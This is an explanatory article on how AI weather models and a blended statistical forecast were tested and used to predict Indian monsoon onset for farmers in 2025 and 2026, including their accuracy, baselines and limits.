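Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the arrival of past monsoons. They started forecasts twice a week from the beginning of each May, rather than just before the known arrival, so that false alarms would count. India's rain-gauge records go back to 1901, so they could also test the models on 1965–1978, before the training data of most of the models began. Up to 15 days ahead, nearly all the models beat the average arrival date, and in the main monsoon region of central India they were typically about two days closer. Beyond 15 days, most did no better than the average date.

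The choice of models for the programme depended on practical matters as well as accuracy.

| AI model | Used in 2025? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | yes | useful several weeks ahead and quick to run |
| NeuralGCM | yes | useful several weeks ahead and quick to run |
| GraphCast | no | not good enough several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | no | in some years it forecast no arrival at all |
| FuXi-S2S | no | the team could not run it in real time |
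| GenCast | no | too expensive to test on many past seasons |

The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, says the two chosen models consistently outperformed the others, but the paper reports that no model was best throughout and that there were too few seasons to rank them definitively. GenCast stood out in the years on which the team tested it.

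The stricter baseline showed that, more than a week ahead, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat what a farmer could work out from past start dates and the fact that the rains had not yet come. The models also gave probabilities that were too high. They had looked useful further ahead against the usual baseline, so a team that relied on it might have sent farmers forecasts that were worse than the farmers' own expectations.

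Aitken and colleagues dealt with this by using a form of logistic regression to blend the two AI forecasts with the conditional probabilities. The blend can give more weight to the AI models for the coming week and to past dates for later weeks. It also gives less weight to a forecast wet spell at times of year when such spells have often been false starts. This adjustment matters because no current AI model can forecast rain far enough ahead to rule out the dry spell directly.

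In tests on 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the stricter baseline. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted up to four weeks. In tests on 1965–1978, it was smaller and lasted up to three weeks. Neither test was fully independent, because the AI models' training data overlapped with much of the later period and the researchers had used the earlier period to help choose the models. They think the resulting bias is small.

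### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The forecasts for 2025 did not have this problem, because the team archived them publicly as it made them. Each week, farmers in 13 states received a text message with the chances that lasting rains would begin in the coming weeks. Precision Development, a non-profit, designed the messages and tested them with farmers, as it describes in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). The researchers preferred probabilities to yes-or-no forecasts because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A farmer with irrigation may accept a 30% chance of a false start that would be too high for a farmer whom a failed crop would ruin.

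The season was a demanding test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped advancing for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause. Their Brier score was about 20% better than the usual baseline's, but this was partly because the baseline did badly in such an odd year. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year. It also beat the stricter baseline, which is better evidence that it gave farmers new information. Still, this was only one season, and the 28 grid cells that received forecasts, each about 200 kilometres across, shared much of the same weather.

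Some farmers got their forecasts too late. In seven grid cells, the rains began before the programme sent any message, and in five others it sent a message one to three days after they had begun. One reason was that the programme kept sending messages until the meteorological department declared the monsoon's arrival, which the department defines differently from the farmers. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out of their scores because the model had not caused the delay, so the scores are a better measure of the model than of the service farmers received.

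It is also unclear how much the messages helped. In an earlier experiment in about 250 villages, farmers who received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival changed their plans. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that those who learned to expect a short season planted less land. The economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the Chicago programme, said the 2025 forecasts had probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. The programme announced this figure before surveying farmers about whether they had read the messages or acted on them.

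A single year's harvests can't show whether forecasts help farmers, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of a late monsoon, farmers pay extra for drought-tolerant seed, and the rains then come on time. Those farmers will earn less than their neighbours that year. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. A change shows a benefit only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the farmers understand them, so this measure cannot replace checking the forecasts.

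In May 2026 the meteorological department launched its own system, which combines AI with conventional models. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that it issues forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory. The target is again a five-day wet spell with no long dry spell in the next 30 days. The minister responsible gave the system's error as four days. That single figure does not show how much less accurate the forecasts are at four weeks than at one.

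The department's separate forecast that year put the monsoon's arrival in Kerala at 26 May, plus or minus four days, but the rains came on 4 June. Kumari (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 Ends 13% Below Normal, Fourth-Lowest Since 2001*, reports that this was only the second miss since the Kerala forecasts began in 2005. The monsoon then ran seven to ten days late across several central and western states, and central India got half its usual rain in June. According to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, the delay and the erratic rain left small farmers less time to sow.

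The new block forecasts come from a different system, so the Kerala miss does not show whether they were wrong. Nobody appears to have published scores for them. The Indian programme is due to be rolled out in 30 countries within two years, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. Many of those countries will have shorter rainfall records than India's for testing the models. Aitken and colleagues found that the blend lost little accuracy when they gave its statistical part fewer years of data, but they tested this in India.
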